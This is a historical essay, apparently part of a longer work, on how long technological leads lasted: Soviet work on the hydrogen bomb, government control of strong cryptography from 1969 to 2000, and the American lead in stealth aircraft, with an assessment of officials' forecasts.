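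Fuchs attended a secret conference on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos in April 1946, shortly before he returned to Britain. In a secret memorandum of May 1952, Bethe argued that nearly everything Fuchs could have learned there had turned out to be wrong, and that a Soviet project based on it would have failed as the American one had. He wrote that it would be "a most remarkable coincidence" if the Soviets had then taken the same course as the Americans. Teller replied that August that the successful design was "a relatively slight modification of ideas generally known in 1946", so Fuchs might have given the Soviets a head start. Neither man is known to have used his view to predict when the Soviets would have a hydrogen bomb.

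Both were partly right. Soviet physicists did pursue the failed American design, and they reached a dead end only around the start of 1954. But Fuchs and the mathematician John von Neumann had worked in 1946 on an early version of one part of the later idea. De Geer (2018), in *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, recalls a 1996 conference in Russia at which Vladimir Barkovsky, a former Soviet intelligence chief, said he had collected the papers from Fuchs in London on 13 March 1948. Barkovsky also showed sketches from them. De Geer relied on an article he wrote soon after the conference, so his account is more reliable than one written from memory 22 years later, though Barkovsky had an obvious interest in his service's reputation.

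In Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, the historian Gennady Gorelik writes that Yakov Zeldovich, who ran the Soviet hydrogen bomb work, studied Fuchs's report in 1948 and missed the importance of this part. The Americans, who had held the same papers since 1946, had missed it too. Gorelik thinks that Andrei Sakharov, who never saw the report, had the idea independently in 1954, and that Zeldovich then recognised it. German Goncharov, a veteran of Sakharov's group, thought instead that Soviet scientists remembered Fuchs's report that spring, after the Bravo test produced an explosion almost 40 times as powerful as the Soviet one. There is no sign that anybody in the Soviet project made this comparison in 1954.

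Fuchs probably helped the Soviets most by accident. His 1948 report was so elaborate that Soviet leaders took it as proof of a large American effort, which did not yet exist. They set up a second team of theorists, including Sakharov, to assist Zeldovich. Within months, Sakharov had invented the bomb that the Soviets tested in 1953.

De Geer also describes a possible leak from the Soviet Union to the United States. Arnold Kramish, who worked with the CIA on Soviet nuclear intelligence, told De Geer that he had given Ulam a report on Soviet fusion experiments shortly before the breakthrough of 1951. Kramish believed that Ulam got his idea from this report. Bethe instead attributed the idea to Ulam's work on ordinary atomic bombs at the time. Bethe's explanation is simpler, and he was closer to the work at Los Alamos.

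### An unnamed spy

Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman argued in *The Nuclear Express* that the Soviets got the idea for the hydrogen bomb from a spy at Los Alamos who has never been identified. Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008) reports that historians found the case sketchy but worth investigating. Reed reasons that somebody must have told the Soviets more than Fuchs's papers did, because those papers had not led the Americans to the idea before 1951 and so would hardly have led the Soviets to it in 1954.

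The best testimony that the Soviets had a hint from outside comes from Lev Feoktistov, who worked under Zeldovich. He thought the Third Idea came too suddenly to be wholly Soviet. He remembered no drawings or data from abroad, but thought a few words from a well-placed spy would have been enough for Sakharov and Zeldovich. Other veterans' accounts of the discovery differ. One credits Sakharov, and another describes Zeldovich bursting into his study with the answer. Sakharov himself wrote that several people had the idea at about the same time. These memories could reflect a joint invention or a shared tip.

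Wellerstein and Geist think the Soviets did not need a tip. In a January 1954 memo, Zeldovich and Sakharov proposed part of the final scheme, and the memo's sketch appears to include a version of the 1953 bomb. The physicists had been struggling to make that bomb more powerful, and the new idea avoided that problem. This evidence makes the discovery look less sudden than Feoktistov remembered, though it does not rule out a tip later that spring.

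Two further arguments count against the idea that a spy gave the Soviets the design. Even after they had their own design, Soviet scientists were unsure whether American bombs worked the same way, which would be odd if someone had told them. The second argument is weaker. Sakharov later became the country's most famous dissident, and the security services would surely have liked to announce that he had stolen his greatest invention, but they might have kept quiet to protect a source.

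### Clues in the fallout

*The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) proposed that the Americans gave the secret away themselves, because debris from their test of November 1952 contained a clue to the central idea. A nuclear explosion in the open air scatters radioactive debris around the world, and a rival can collect it and work out what happened inside the bomb.

Officials had worried at the time that the Soviets would learn from the test's debris. Vannevar Bush urged the secretary of state to postpone the test, and Oppenheimer later said of the Soviets, "We thought that they would get a lot of information out of it." Bush knew how much could be learned from debris because he had led the panel that reviewed the evidence of the first Soviet atomic test. In 1953, Bethe and his colleagues took only a month to conclude from debris that the new Soviet bomb was not of the American type. They could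 also estimate how much uranium it had contained.

Bethe agreed that the Soviets would have needed about three years to study the American debris and build a bomb, but he admitted that he could not prove it. His main evidence was that British scientists had told him in 1960 that they found the idea by analysing debris from the 1955 Soviet test. The Americans had given them the debris for a second opinion. Bethe said that the British had also needed about three years, but Britain tested its bomb in 1957, at most about two years after the Soviet test.

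The British case shows that a country could learn the idea from fallout, but, as Hirsch and Mathews concede, there is no direct evidence that the Soviet Union did. York notes that Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet project, took a special interest in American fallout, yet no known Soviet account describes finding the idea in it. If the Soviets had found it there soon after November 1952, they would hardly have spent all of 1953 on designs that it made obsolete. The fallout may have helped them later or confirmed a guess, but independent invention fits the documents best.

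### Britain, China and France

None of the American participants in the debate of 1949–50 predicted when a third country would build a hydrogen bomb, and in their memoranda they discussed only the Soviet Union as a rival. In June 1953 the CIA judged that China was so short of scientists and equipment that it was unlikely to contribute to the science of the communist bloc. That estimate covered only the period to 1957 and was probably fair for those years, but by 1967 China had a hydrogen bomb.

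China also overtook France, which tested its first atomic bomb in 1960 and needed about eight more years for a hydrogen bomb. China needed about three years after its atomic test of 1964. Bethe suggested that the French had collected debris on the ground, which works less well than collecting it from the air, and the Americans gave them none. He could not explain China's speed, which he called "a puzzle".

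### What waiting would have cost the United States

York asked what would have happened if Truman had followed the General Advisory Committee's advice in 1950. He assumed that the United States gave up the hydrogen bomb but kept improving its atomic bombs, and that the Soviets carried on with their hydrogen bomb anyway. In this scenario, the Soviets would still have tested their first fusion bomb in August 1953, as they did. The Americans would have detected the test at once and started a crash programme.

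The American programme took two years and nine months from Truman's decision to the first test. York thought a programme started later would have been at least as fast, because it would have had better computers, more political support and results from smaller fusion experiments. He expected that it would have produced a hydrogen bomb between September 1955 and April 1956. In his worst plausible case, the Soviets would have tested theirs in November 1955, as they actually did, at about the same time as the Americans. In his most probable case, the Soviets would have needed until 1957 or 1958 without an American test to show them that a better design existed. Waiting would then have delayed the American bomb by about three years, but the United States would still have been first.

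York also thought there was a smaller chance, well below 50 percent, that the delay would have let Eisenhower and Khrushchev agree not to build such weapons. Bush had hoped for a similar agreement in 1952, a ban on further tests, which any country could have verified by watching for explosions.

Later evidence makes York's most probable case less likely. According to Wellerstein and Geist, by August 1955 the Soviets had a larger version of their 1953 bomb ready to test, with a predicted yield of 1.8 megatons. They postponed the test only because they expected the Third Idea to produce a better and cheaper bomb. Without that idea, they would probably still have had a megaton bomb in 1955, though a costly one.

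If the Soviets found the Third Idea on their own, they might also have found it without an American example. But that would make it more believable that the Americans could have found it in time too. York's dates depend on the Americans doing so, because a US programme begun in 1953 would have needed this idea, which Bethe considered close to a miracle.

York thought that even if it had not come, the large American stock of atomic bombs would still have been enough to keep the country safe. McMahon told Truman in 1949 that it would take about 143 atomic bombs to destroy as much as one hydrogen bomb that devastated 1,000 square miles. But his figure was for the atomic bombs of 1949, and the 0.5-megaton atomic bomb of 1952 was about 25 times as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki.

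## Government control of strong cryptography, 1969–2000

From the end of the Second World War until about 1970, governments had a near-monopoly on serious cryptography, the making and breaking of ciphers. Then banks and computer companies began to need encryption, and university researchers began to study it. To protect its lead, a government could keep its own discoveries secret or try to stop other people from publishing or exporting theirs. It could not buy up a scarce material, as the Americans had tried to do with uranium, because a cipher is only a set of instructions. The British and American governments tried these methods of control, with very different results.

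### Keys and how to share them

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In computer encryption, the key is a string of bits (zeros and ones), and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. An attacker with no better method can try every key, which is called brute force. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

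Until the 1970s, sender and recipient needed the same secret key before they could communicate, so armed forces had to make and deliver keys in huge quantities. Public-key cryptography removed this need. In one form, the Diffie–Hellman exchange, two people agree on a secret number while an eavesdropper hears everything they send. Suppose Alice and Bob openly choose the numbers 5 and 23:

| Step | Alice | Bob |
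|---|---|---|
| Picks a secret number | 6 | 7 |
| Raises 5 to that power | 15,625 | 78,125 |
| Divides by 23 and sends the remainder | 8 | 17 |
| Raises the number received to the secret power | 17⁶ = 24,137,569 | 8⁷ = 2,097,152 |
| Divides by 23 and keeps the remainder | 12 | 12 |

Both end up with 12 because each has, in effect, raised 5 to the power of 6 × 7. They can now use 12 as the key to an ordinary cipher. The eavesdropper has heard 5, 23, 8 and 17, but needs one of the secret powers to work out the key. She can try all the possible powers when the numbers are this small, but nobody has published a method that would let an ordinary computer find a secret power in a reasonable time when they are hundreds of digits long.

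### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, was the first to have the basic idea of secure communication without a shared secret. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he recalls that everyone, including him, had thought this was obviously impossible. Then he read a wartime Bell Telephone report proposing that the person receiving a call add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards. The recipient needed no key, because he took part in hiding the message. In January 1970 Ellis proved that the same thing was possible with ordinary text. His proof used look-up tables too large to build, and he left the practical version to colleagues who knew more number theory.

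Clifford Cocks found one almost four years later. *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) proposed that the recipient multiply two large prime numbers and send out the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the two primes, which are very slow to work out from the product. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT later published essentially the same method, now called RSA.

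| Method | Secret work | Public work | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| General idea | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| RSA | Cocks, 20 November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 4 April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Diffie–Hellman exchange | Malcolm Williamson, 10 August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months or more |
| Knapsack scheme | None | Merkle and Hellman, October 1977 | None |

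The lead on the key exchange is hard to date. *So who invented public key encryption?* (2019) credits Williamson with discovering it several years before Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published it. But Williamson's 1974 paper, *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field*, describes a different scheme, which takes three messages instead of two. He did not write up the key exchange until August 1976. Ellis recalls that Williamson had thought of it much earlier, but gives no date. The knapsack scheme originated with researchers outside government, though it proved weak.

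GCHQ made little use of its lead. In December 1977, when all these methods were public, it was still considering possible applications, and many people there worried that an impostor could send out a key in someone else's name. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had known of the British work for years and shared that worry. It also doubted that factoring large numbers would stay difficult, and it was still unconvinced around 1980. It later used RSA to exchange keys in a secure telephone.

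Ellis later told Diffie that outsiders had done much more with the idea than GCHQ had. GCHQ disclosed its work only in 1997, according to the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis’s papers on public key cryptography* reports that GCHQ's director released Ellis's original papers with a speech at MIT. By then the methods had been public for decades.

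### DES and a secret method of attack

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards asked industry for a cipher that could protect the government's unclassified computer data. According to the NSA's internal history, once top secret, the agency worried that a good public cipher might spread to foreign governments, drug traffickers and terrorists whose messages it wanted to read. But the NSA had recently discovered that the Soviets were listening to the telephone calls of American officials and defence companies on a large scale, and it decided that protecting American communications mattered more.

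While IBM was developing a cipher, the NSA helped strengthen it against every attack except brute force. The NSA also tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, which would have made brute force 65,536 times easier. The two settled on 56 bits. The resulting cipher, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), became official in 1977.

The designers had in mind an attack now called differential cryptanalysis. DES mixes the message with parts of the key in 16 rounds, and an attacker who doesn't know the key soon loses track of the message. But he may be able to get the target's machine to encrypt two messages that differ in a way he has chosen. Mixing in a key bit either flips the corresponding bits of both messages or leaves both alone, so the difference stays the same whatever the key is. Look-up tables called S-boxes then scramble the difference, but they turn some differences into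 others more often than chance would. With enough pairs, the attacker can spot these patterns and work out the key.

Coppersmith (1994), a member of the IBM team that designed DES, revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974. They designed the S-boxes so that any given change in the input would produce any particular change in the output at most a quarter of the time. They also made the attacker get past many S-boxes, which multiplied these small probabilities together. Breaking DES with differential cryptanalysis would require the target's own machine to encrypt about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker.

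IBM said nothing about differential cryptanalysis for two decades. After discussions with the NSA, it concluded that explaining the design of DES would reveal the attack, which worked on many other ciphers, and so reduce the American advantage in cryptography. Outsiders rediscovered the method in pieces. Bert den Boer used some of the ideas against a Japanese cipher in 1988, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) showed that the method would break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer, and versions with up to 15 rounds faster than brute force, though DES itself has 16.

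This lead lasted about 16 years, much longer than GCHQ's. The difference was partly luck, but academics in the 1970s were also more interested in designing new ciphers than in attacking them, and IBM had already protected DES, the most obvious target.

The secrecy led critics to suspect that the unexplained S-boxes hid a "trap door" that let the NSA read everything. A Senate committee cleared the agency, but this did little to reassure them. Coppersmith had an obvious interest in defending his own design, but Biham and Shamir's results support him, since the attack works much less well on DES than on similar ciphers.

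The IBM team did not anticipate every attack. In the early 1990s Mitsuru Matsui developed linear cryptanalysis, which needs less text and works on messages the attacker did not choose. Coppersmith describes a design rule that would have given more protection against this attack, but he did not recall the team using that rule. It is not publicly known whether the NSA knew of the attack. AI systems now also find new attacks, as Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes, and this may make such secrets harder to keep.

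### The dispute over academic publication

According to the NSA's history, the agency "hunted diligently for a way to stop cryptography from going public". The government was paying for much of the research through National Science Foundation grants to Hellman and Rivest. In April 1977 two NSA officials visited the foundation to discuss this funding, but John Pasta, who ran the relevant division, refused to let the agency control future grants. The NSA had reviewed Rivest's application, but the wording was so general that the agency's reviewers did not notice that he might rediscover something they considered secret.

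In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was about to hold a symposium on cryptography in Ithaca, New York. Without mentioning where he worked, he argued that the export rules for weapons covered cryptography and that many of the speakers would therefore need government permission to publish. Researchers hurried to get legal advice, and a journalist at *Science* soon discovered who Meyer was. The symposium went ahead, and in 1978 Justice Department lawyers concluded that applying the rules this way to academic papers would be unconstitutional.

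Admiral Bobby Inman, who became director of the NSA in the same month as Meyer's letter, then tried persuasion. In a speech in January 1979 he warned that unrestrained public discussion of cryptology would seriously damage the government's ability to intercept foreign messages and protect its own. The NSA worried mainly that academics would teach foreign governments to use better ciphers. In 1981 a panel of university representatives agreed to a voluntary system in which researchers would send papers to the NSA before publishing them.

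Inman gave no date, so his warning has no duration ratio. The warning is also hard to check, because the people who know how many foreign governments improved their ciphers after reading academic papers have not disclosed the number.

### Export rules, PGP and the Clipper chip

The government still had its rules on exports, which treated encryption software as a munition. In practice they set a limit on key length.

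| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1991 | Philip Zimmermann releases PGP, a free program for encrypting email |
| 1992 | Government agrees to approve exports of two ciphers quickly if their keys have only 40 bits |
| April 1993 | Government announces the Clipper chip |
| February 1995 | Daniel Bernstein sues over the export rules |
| August 1995 | A French researcher breaks a 40-bit key from the export version of Netscape's web browser in about eight days |
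| January 1997 | Companies may export 56-bit keys if they promise to build in access for the police |
| July 1998 | Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine breaks a DES key in 56 hours |
| September 1998 | Government drops the police-access condition for 56-bit keys |
| January 2000 | Companies may export retail products with keys of any length after one review |

Somebody put PGP on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. Zimmermann designed the first version's cipher himself, and it turned out to be weak. The second version, in 1992, used a Swiss cipher with a 128-bit key, and volunteers in Europe and New Zealand did much of the programming, so American users were by then importing strong encryption. Federal investigators spent three years deciding whether to charge Zimmermann with exporting a munition, then dropped the case in January 1996. The export rules did not cover printed books,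 so supporters later published the program's source code on paper, mailed it to Europe and scanned it back into computers there.

The government offered everyone strong encryption through the Clipper chip, on the condition that it kept a copy of every key. Two agencies would each hold half of each key, and the police could get both halves with legal authorization. Few people wanted the chip. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could keep the encryption while disabling the government's access.

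Bernstein was a graduate student who wanted to publish a cipher he had written, and officials had told him he needed a licence as an arms exporter. A federal appeals court held in May 1999 that the rules violated his freedom of speech. The court later agreed to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing.

### Predictions by officials and critics

The clearest numerical forecast of the period concerned a cipher rather than a country's lead. In August 1977, *Scientific American* published Rivest's estimate that factoring a 125-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years. In April 1994, about 600 volunteers factored a slightly longer number that the magazine had set as a challenge to its readers. The duration ratio is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. Rivest had assumed the methods and machines of 1977, much as Groves had assumed the American timetable for the atomic bomb, but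 mathematicians found much faster methods and the internet let strangers combine their computers.

Seven cryptographers made a more accurate prediction in January 1996, when they estimated that new systems would need keys of at least 90 bits to protect information for 20 years. Twenty years later, nobody had publicly broken a key that long by brute force, so the ratio of actual to predicted duration is at least 1.

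Critics of DES focused more on the cost of breaking it than on when it would be broken. At a conference in August 1976, some argued that a machine costing about $9 million could do it. The bureau's defenders thought DES was secure against virtually any attack then feasible, and the bureau promised to review it every five years. By 1993 the cryptographer Michael Wiener had designed, on paper, a machine that could find a key in days, according to the *Cyphernomicon*, a guide popular with campaigners for free encryption. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine to break DES for less than $250,000.

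The critics were right that 56 bits was too short to last, but they probably underestimated what a machine to search for the key would have cost in 1976. If the cost of computing halved every two years, the 1998 machine would have cost around $500 million in 1976. The comparison is crude, because the machine they priced and the 1998 machine might not have been equally fast. The argument over key length was worth having, because the 56-hour search of 1998 would have taken about 13 minutes with the 48-bit key that the NSA had wanted and about 20 months with a 64-bit key.

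In July 1997 the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, told the Senate that widespread strong encryption without police access would ultimately devastate the fight against crime and terrorism. "Ultimately" sets no date, so the prediction can't be scored, but the federal courts' annual wiretap reports give some idea of the pace. In 2000, investigators met encryption in 22 wiretaps, but it never kept them out. The report for 2012 was the first to list cases in which encryption did keep investigators out, and there were four. These figures understate the problem because they omit locked devices and criminals whom nobody tried to tap, but the damage to wiretapping came much more slowly than the testimony suggested.

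The National Research Council, which advises the US government, took the opposite side in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Its committee, most of whose members had seen classified evidence, concluded that widespread encryption had more advantages than disadvantages and was inevitable in the long run. The prediction of inevitability was right but also had no date. The committee recommended that companies be allowed to export 56-bit DES easily. The government essentially agreed in September 1998, two months after the foundation's machine showed that DES was no longer safe.

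Only the Clinton administration set something like a deadline. From January 1997, it let companies export products with 56-bit keys if they agreed to build police access into their products within two years. It dropped this condition after 20 months, and products with police access never became common.

### Whether the controls bought time

Throughout this period, a determined foreigner could get strong encryption. The government had published DES in full in the Federal Register, where any foreign programmer could read it. By June 1999, a survey by George Washington University researchers had found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong ciphers. If the milestone is when a determined user abroad could get a good cipher, the rules of the 1990s gave the United States no lead.

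Export controls affected people who relied on the encryption built into their software. Americans could get Netscape's browser with 128-bit keys from about 1995, while most users abroad had the 40-bit version until the rules changed in January 2000. By this measure, the American lead lasted about five years. Many companies did not want to sell two versions of a product, so the rules also held back encryption inside the United States. The National Research Council's committee accepted that the controls had slowed the spread of strong encryption, a delay that was useful to the intelligence agencies.

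The controls explain only part of the delay. Around 1980, the NSA noticed that hardly anyone was hurrying to buy DES equipment, although it had been on sale for several years. Most people did not think anyone was listening. The strongest argument for the controls is the intelligence that the delay produced, but outsiders can't check this argument because the amount is secret.

The export rules were meant to keep foreign communications readable for a few years, but they were still leaving American websites vulnerable 15 years after they ended. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still supported the weak export encryption, including Diffie–Hellman exchanges with numbers short enough to break. An attacker could trick a modern browser and server into using it.

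### The NSA's elliptic curves

When the export rules were relaxed, some cryptographers suspected that the NSA had found a less visible way to keep its advantage. In 2000 the government published a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that serve the same purposes as Diffie–Hellman and RSA with much shorter keys. Millions of users share the same curve, so a secret weakness in it would be extremely valuable. A curve's makers can derive it from a starting number, the seed, by a scrambling process that nobody can reverse. This is meant to show that they didn't design the curve to be weak, but they could still try seeds until one produced a weak curve. The NSA had supplied the seeds for the published curves without explaining where they came from.

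The best available explanation for the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves had been that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, made them from a joke sentence about giving himself and a colleague a raise, then forgot the wording. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reports that an ordinary random number generator, started from a computer's clock, produced the seeds, which its researchers discovered using the company's Claude model. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reproduced the result with his own program. The most widely used curve, P-256, came from the 1,842nd number that the generator produced after starting from a clock reading on 16 August 1997.

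This limits how many seeds the NSA could have tried. In 2017 Bernstein, the former plaintiff, and Tanja Lange described how an agency free to choose among about 2⁷⁰ seeds might have found a curve with a rare, unknown weakness. Valsorda calculates that the NSA had at most about 2³⁰ choices, roughly a trillion times fewer, even if it could pick any second in 1997 and 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable curves after it. Outside cryptographers have studied these curves for over 25 years, and ought to have come across any weakness common enough to turn up in so few tries.

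The generator produced about twice as many valid seeds as the government published, and Valsorda could not find the rule that rejected the others. He suggests that a bug in the original program may be responsible, but none of the explanations he tried fits well. His calculation already includes a generous allowance for the missing seeds.

The curves therefore appear to be free of a deliberate backdoor, but the suspicion was reasonable. Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that the NSA did put a backdoor in another standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. Schneier (2023) notes in *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* that the generator's constants are separate from the curve seeds, so evidence that clears the seeds does not apply to the generator.

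## The American lead in stealth aircraft, 1977–2026

A stealth aircraft reflects so little radar energy that defenders usually notice it too late to shoot it down. Lockheed flew the first one, a small demonstrator called Have Blue, over the Nevada desert on 1 December 1977. No other country flew a stealth fighter until Russia's T-50 took off in January 2010, and China's J-20 followed a year later. The American lead lasted more than three decades, even though much of the theory behind stealth was public before Lockheed began. In public-key cryptography, by comparison, outsiders caught up with secret government work in less than seven years.

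### Radar cross-section

A radar sends out radio waves and picks up the echo. An aircraft's radar cross-section measures the strength of that echo. It is the area of an imaginary target that would return the same echo if it scattered all the incoming radar energy equally in every direction. It depends on the angle at which the waves hit the aircraft, and it can be far smaller than the aircraft itself.

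Weakening an aircraft's echo shortens a radar's range by a smaller proportion. The outgoing wave spreads out as it travels, so an aircraft twice as far away receives a quarter of the energy. The echo spreads in the same way on its return, so the radar receives a sixteenth. In general, the power received is proportional to σ/R⁴, where σ is the cross-section and R is the distance. The radar can't detect the aircraft when the power falls below some minimum, so the maximum range is proportional to the fourth root of σ.

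Suppose a radar can detect a bomber with a cross-section of 10 square metres at 400 kilometres:

| Cross-section | Reduction | Detection range |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m² | None | 400 km |
| 1 m² | 10 times | 225 km |
| 0.1 m² | 100 times | 126 km |
| 0.001 m² | 10,000 times | 40 km |

Designers must therefore cut the cross-section 10,000-fold to cut the range tenfold. If the bomber flies straight at the radar at 900 kilometres per hour, the shorter range reduces the warning time from about 27 minutes to less than three. The area the radar covers shrinks a hundredfold, so the defender needs roughly 100 times as many radars to watch the same territory.

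Most of the reduction comes from the aircraft's shape. A flat surface facing the radar reflects the wave back to it, but a tilted one reflects the wave elsewhere. Two surfaces that meet at a right angle also send the wave straight back, so designers avoid them. Absorbing materials turn some of the remaining energy into heat. *China's New Project 718/J-20 Fighter* (Collins and Erickson, 2011) points out that these surfaces need constant care because wear from each flight increases the cross-section.

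### Ufimtsev's theory

Engineers designing an aircraft with a small radar echo first have to calculate the echo a shape will return. The Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev improved this calculation. A radar wave drives electric currents in a metal surface, and these currents produce the echo. The usual method treated each illuminated patch as part of an endless flat sheet, which ignored the extra currents near edges and bends. Ufimtsev (1962), in *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction*, estimated the effect of these extra currents by comparing each edge with the edge of an infinite wedge, for which physicists already had an exact solution. He then accounted for waves that travel from one edge to another and scatter again.

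The edges of most objects add only a little to the radar echo. But if an aircraft's surfaces reflect the main beam away from the radar, its edges can produce much of the remaining echo, and a designer who ignores them will badly underestimate it. Ufimtsev applied his method to strips, disks, cylinders and cones, which are much simpler than an aircraft.

A Moscow publisher printed the book openly, and in 1971 the US Air Force's Foreign Technology Division issued a publicly available English translation. Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's advanced projects division, the Skunk Works, recalled in his memoirs that his colleague Denys Overholser came across it a few years later. Overholser used its equations in a computer program that predicted the radar echo of a shape made of flat panels. Computers of the time could not do the calculations for curved surfaces, which is why Have Blue and its successor,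 the F-117 attack aircraft, had faceted bodies.

Rich's story may give the book too much credit. The book's foreword describes a rival theory by Joseph Keller, an American mathematician, though it adds that Keller's method breaks down at the boundary between light and shadow. The United States also had practical experience with stealth. According to the transcript in Air Force Magazine's *Pentagon News Conference* (1980), William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, said the country had used an early form of the technology on reconnaissance aircraft in the early 1960s and on cruise missiles in the 1970s. Lockheed would probably have succeeded without Ufimtsev, but more slowly.

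The Soviet Union had Ufimtsev and his book but built nothing comparable. The CIA's *Soviet Work on Radar Cross Section Reduction* (1984) stated with certainty that the Soviets had no programme in the 1970s that combined shaping with radar-absorbing materials. But they had been using such materials on submarines, aircraft and missile warheads for 20 years, with modest success. Ufimtsev, who moved to California in 1990, later said that Soviet designers had taken no interest in his theory.

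Soviet design habits probably contributed to the American lead. A CIA paper reprinted in Smith's *CIA's Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology* explains that Soviet industry preferred simple, low-risk weapons that semi-skilled workers could make with ordinary machine tools. Another, from 1986, puts Soviet scientific computing about ten years behind American and says this held back aerodynamic work. But with a ten-year lag, the Soviets in 1986 would have had roughly the computers that Lockheed had when it designed Have Blue, so the lag explains little of the American lead after that year.

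The Soviets also had less need for stealth, because their bombers faced much weaker air defences than American bombers did. Harold Brown, the US defence secretary in 1980, thought the Soviets had probably spent over $100 billion on air defence, far more than the United States had.

### Forecasts about the Soviet Union, 1980–1988

Brown and Perry announced the existence of stealth technology on 22 August 1980, after several leaks to the press. Reporters asked whether the announcement was meant to answer Ronald Reagan's election-year charge that the administration was soft on defence, and Brown denied it. He said stealth relied on "no new fundamental law of science". The theory was already published, so the Pentagon was protecting its engineering results. Perry listed what it would keep secret: the techniques, how well each one worked, the aircraft under development, their budgets and their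 schedules.

A reporter asked whether the Soviets might match the technology. Brown replied that it depended on how much they did and how fast, and that he knew of no comparable Soviet effort. He named no date, so his answer has no duration ratio. His answer was more careful than the one General Groves gave the Senate in 1945, but less useful for planning.

Over the next eight years, American analysts became more worried about a Soviet stealth aircraft. In its 1984 paper, the CIA judged Soviet theory comparable to American theory, based on openly published Soviet research. It thought interest in the American programme had probably led the Soviets to intensify their research in the early 1980s, and that a Soviet development programme "could be well along before we become aware of it". In July 1985 the intelligence agencies devoted a 30-page estimate, the CIA's *Soviet Reactions to Stealth*,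 to the subject.

By late 1986, most American experts expected the Soviets to field both stealth aircraft and defences against them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Focus* (1986). They also thought it very likely that the United States could widen its lead. In August 1988, a CIA memorandum reprinted by Smith concluded that the Soviets "may be at the prototype stage" because they had acquired Western technology, done their own research and studied the Western press. The analysts also believed that most press articles on stealth only repeated methods already in technical journals and books.

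No Soviet stealth aircraft appeared before the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and the T-50 first flew 21 years after the memorandum. The analysts had written only that a prototype "may" exist, which is too vague to score. Still, they leaned toward expecting the aircraft too early, whereas the CIA in 1949 had expected the Soviet atomic bomb nearly four years too late. They knew that the Soviets understood the theory and seem to have assumed that an aircraft would follow.

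The CIA's 1984 paper predicted that the Soviets would coat some existing aircraft and cruise missiles with radar-absorbing materials before 1990, its only prediction with a deadline. The coatings would cut their radar reflection from the front to a tenth, which by the fourth-root rule shortens the range at which radar can detect them by only 44 percent. The prediction is hard to check because, as the CIA noted, the coatings would hardly change an aircraft's appearance.

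### Gates's forecasts about China

In 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates wanted to stop buying the F-22, the first American stealth fighter built for air combat, after 187 aircraft. Critics said this would put American control of the air at risk, and Gates answered them with forecasts of how many fifth-generation fighters China would have. (The fifth generation includes the F-22, the newer F-35 and the J-20.)

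| Date | Source of forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | Intelligence cited by Gates | Russian fighter in service in 2016, Chinese in 2020 | Russian in December 2020, Chinese in late 2016 |
| 1 June 2009 | Gates | No Chinese fighters in 2020, "a few hundred" in 2025 | About 50 in 2020, at least 300 in 2025 |
| July 2009 | Gates | No Chinese fighters by 2020, "a handful" in 2025 | As above |
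| January 2011 | US intelligence | J-20 in service around 2018 | Late 2016 |
| February 2011 | Gates, citing intelligence | Perhaps 50 Chinese fighters by 2020, "maybe a couple of hundred" by 2025 | As above |

In the April forecast, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *China Didn't Get the Memo* recounts, intelligence analysts expected Russia to beat China by four years. Instead, China finished four years ahead.

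Gates changed his forecast for 2025 within weeks. In June, he told airmen in Alaska that China would have a few hundred stealth fighters by then, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. In a July speech in Chicago, quoted by Inside Defense, he predicted only a handful of comparable aircraft. The word "comparable" may explain the difference, if he thought most of the Chinese aircraft would be inferior. But the lower forecast also suited his argument better, because he was threatening a presidential veto of any bill that funded more F-22s.

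The J-20 made its first flight on 11 January 2011, while Gates was visiting Beijing. The flight made his forecast for 2020 look doubtful, although the forecast was about aircraft in service. Collins and Erickson report that Gates had told journalists on the way there that he had only predicted a "vast disparity" in numbers. He had also said that China would have none.

The following month he told the Senate that the J-20 had flown perhaps six months to a year earlier than intelligence had expected, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Reasonably Good Shape*. He also gave the revised figures in the table.

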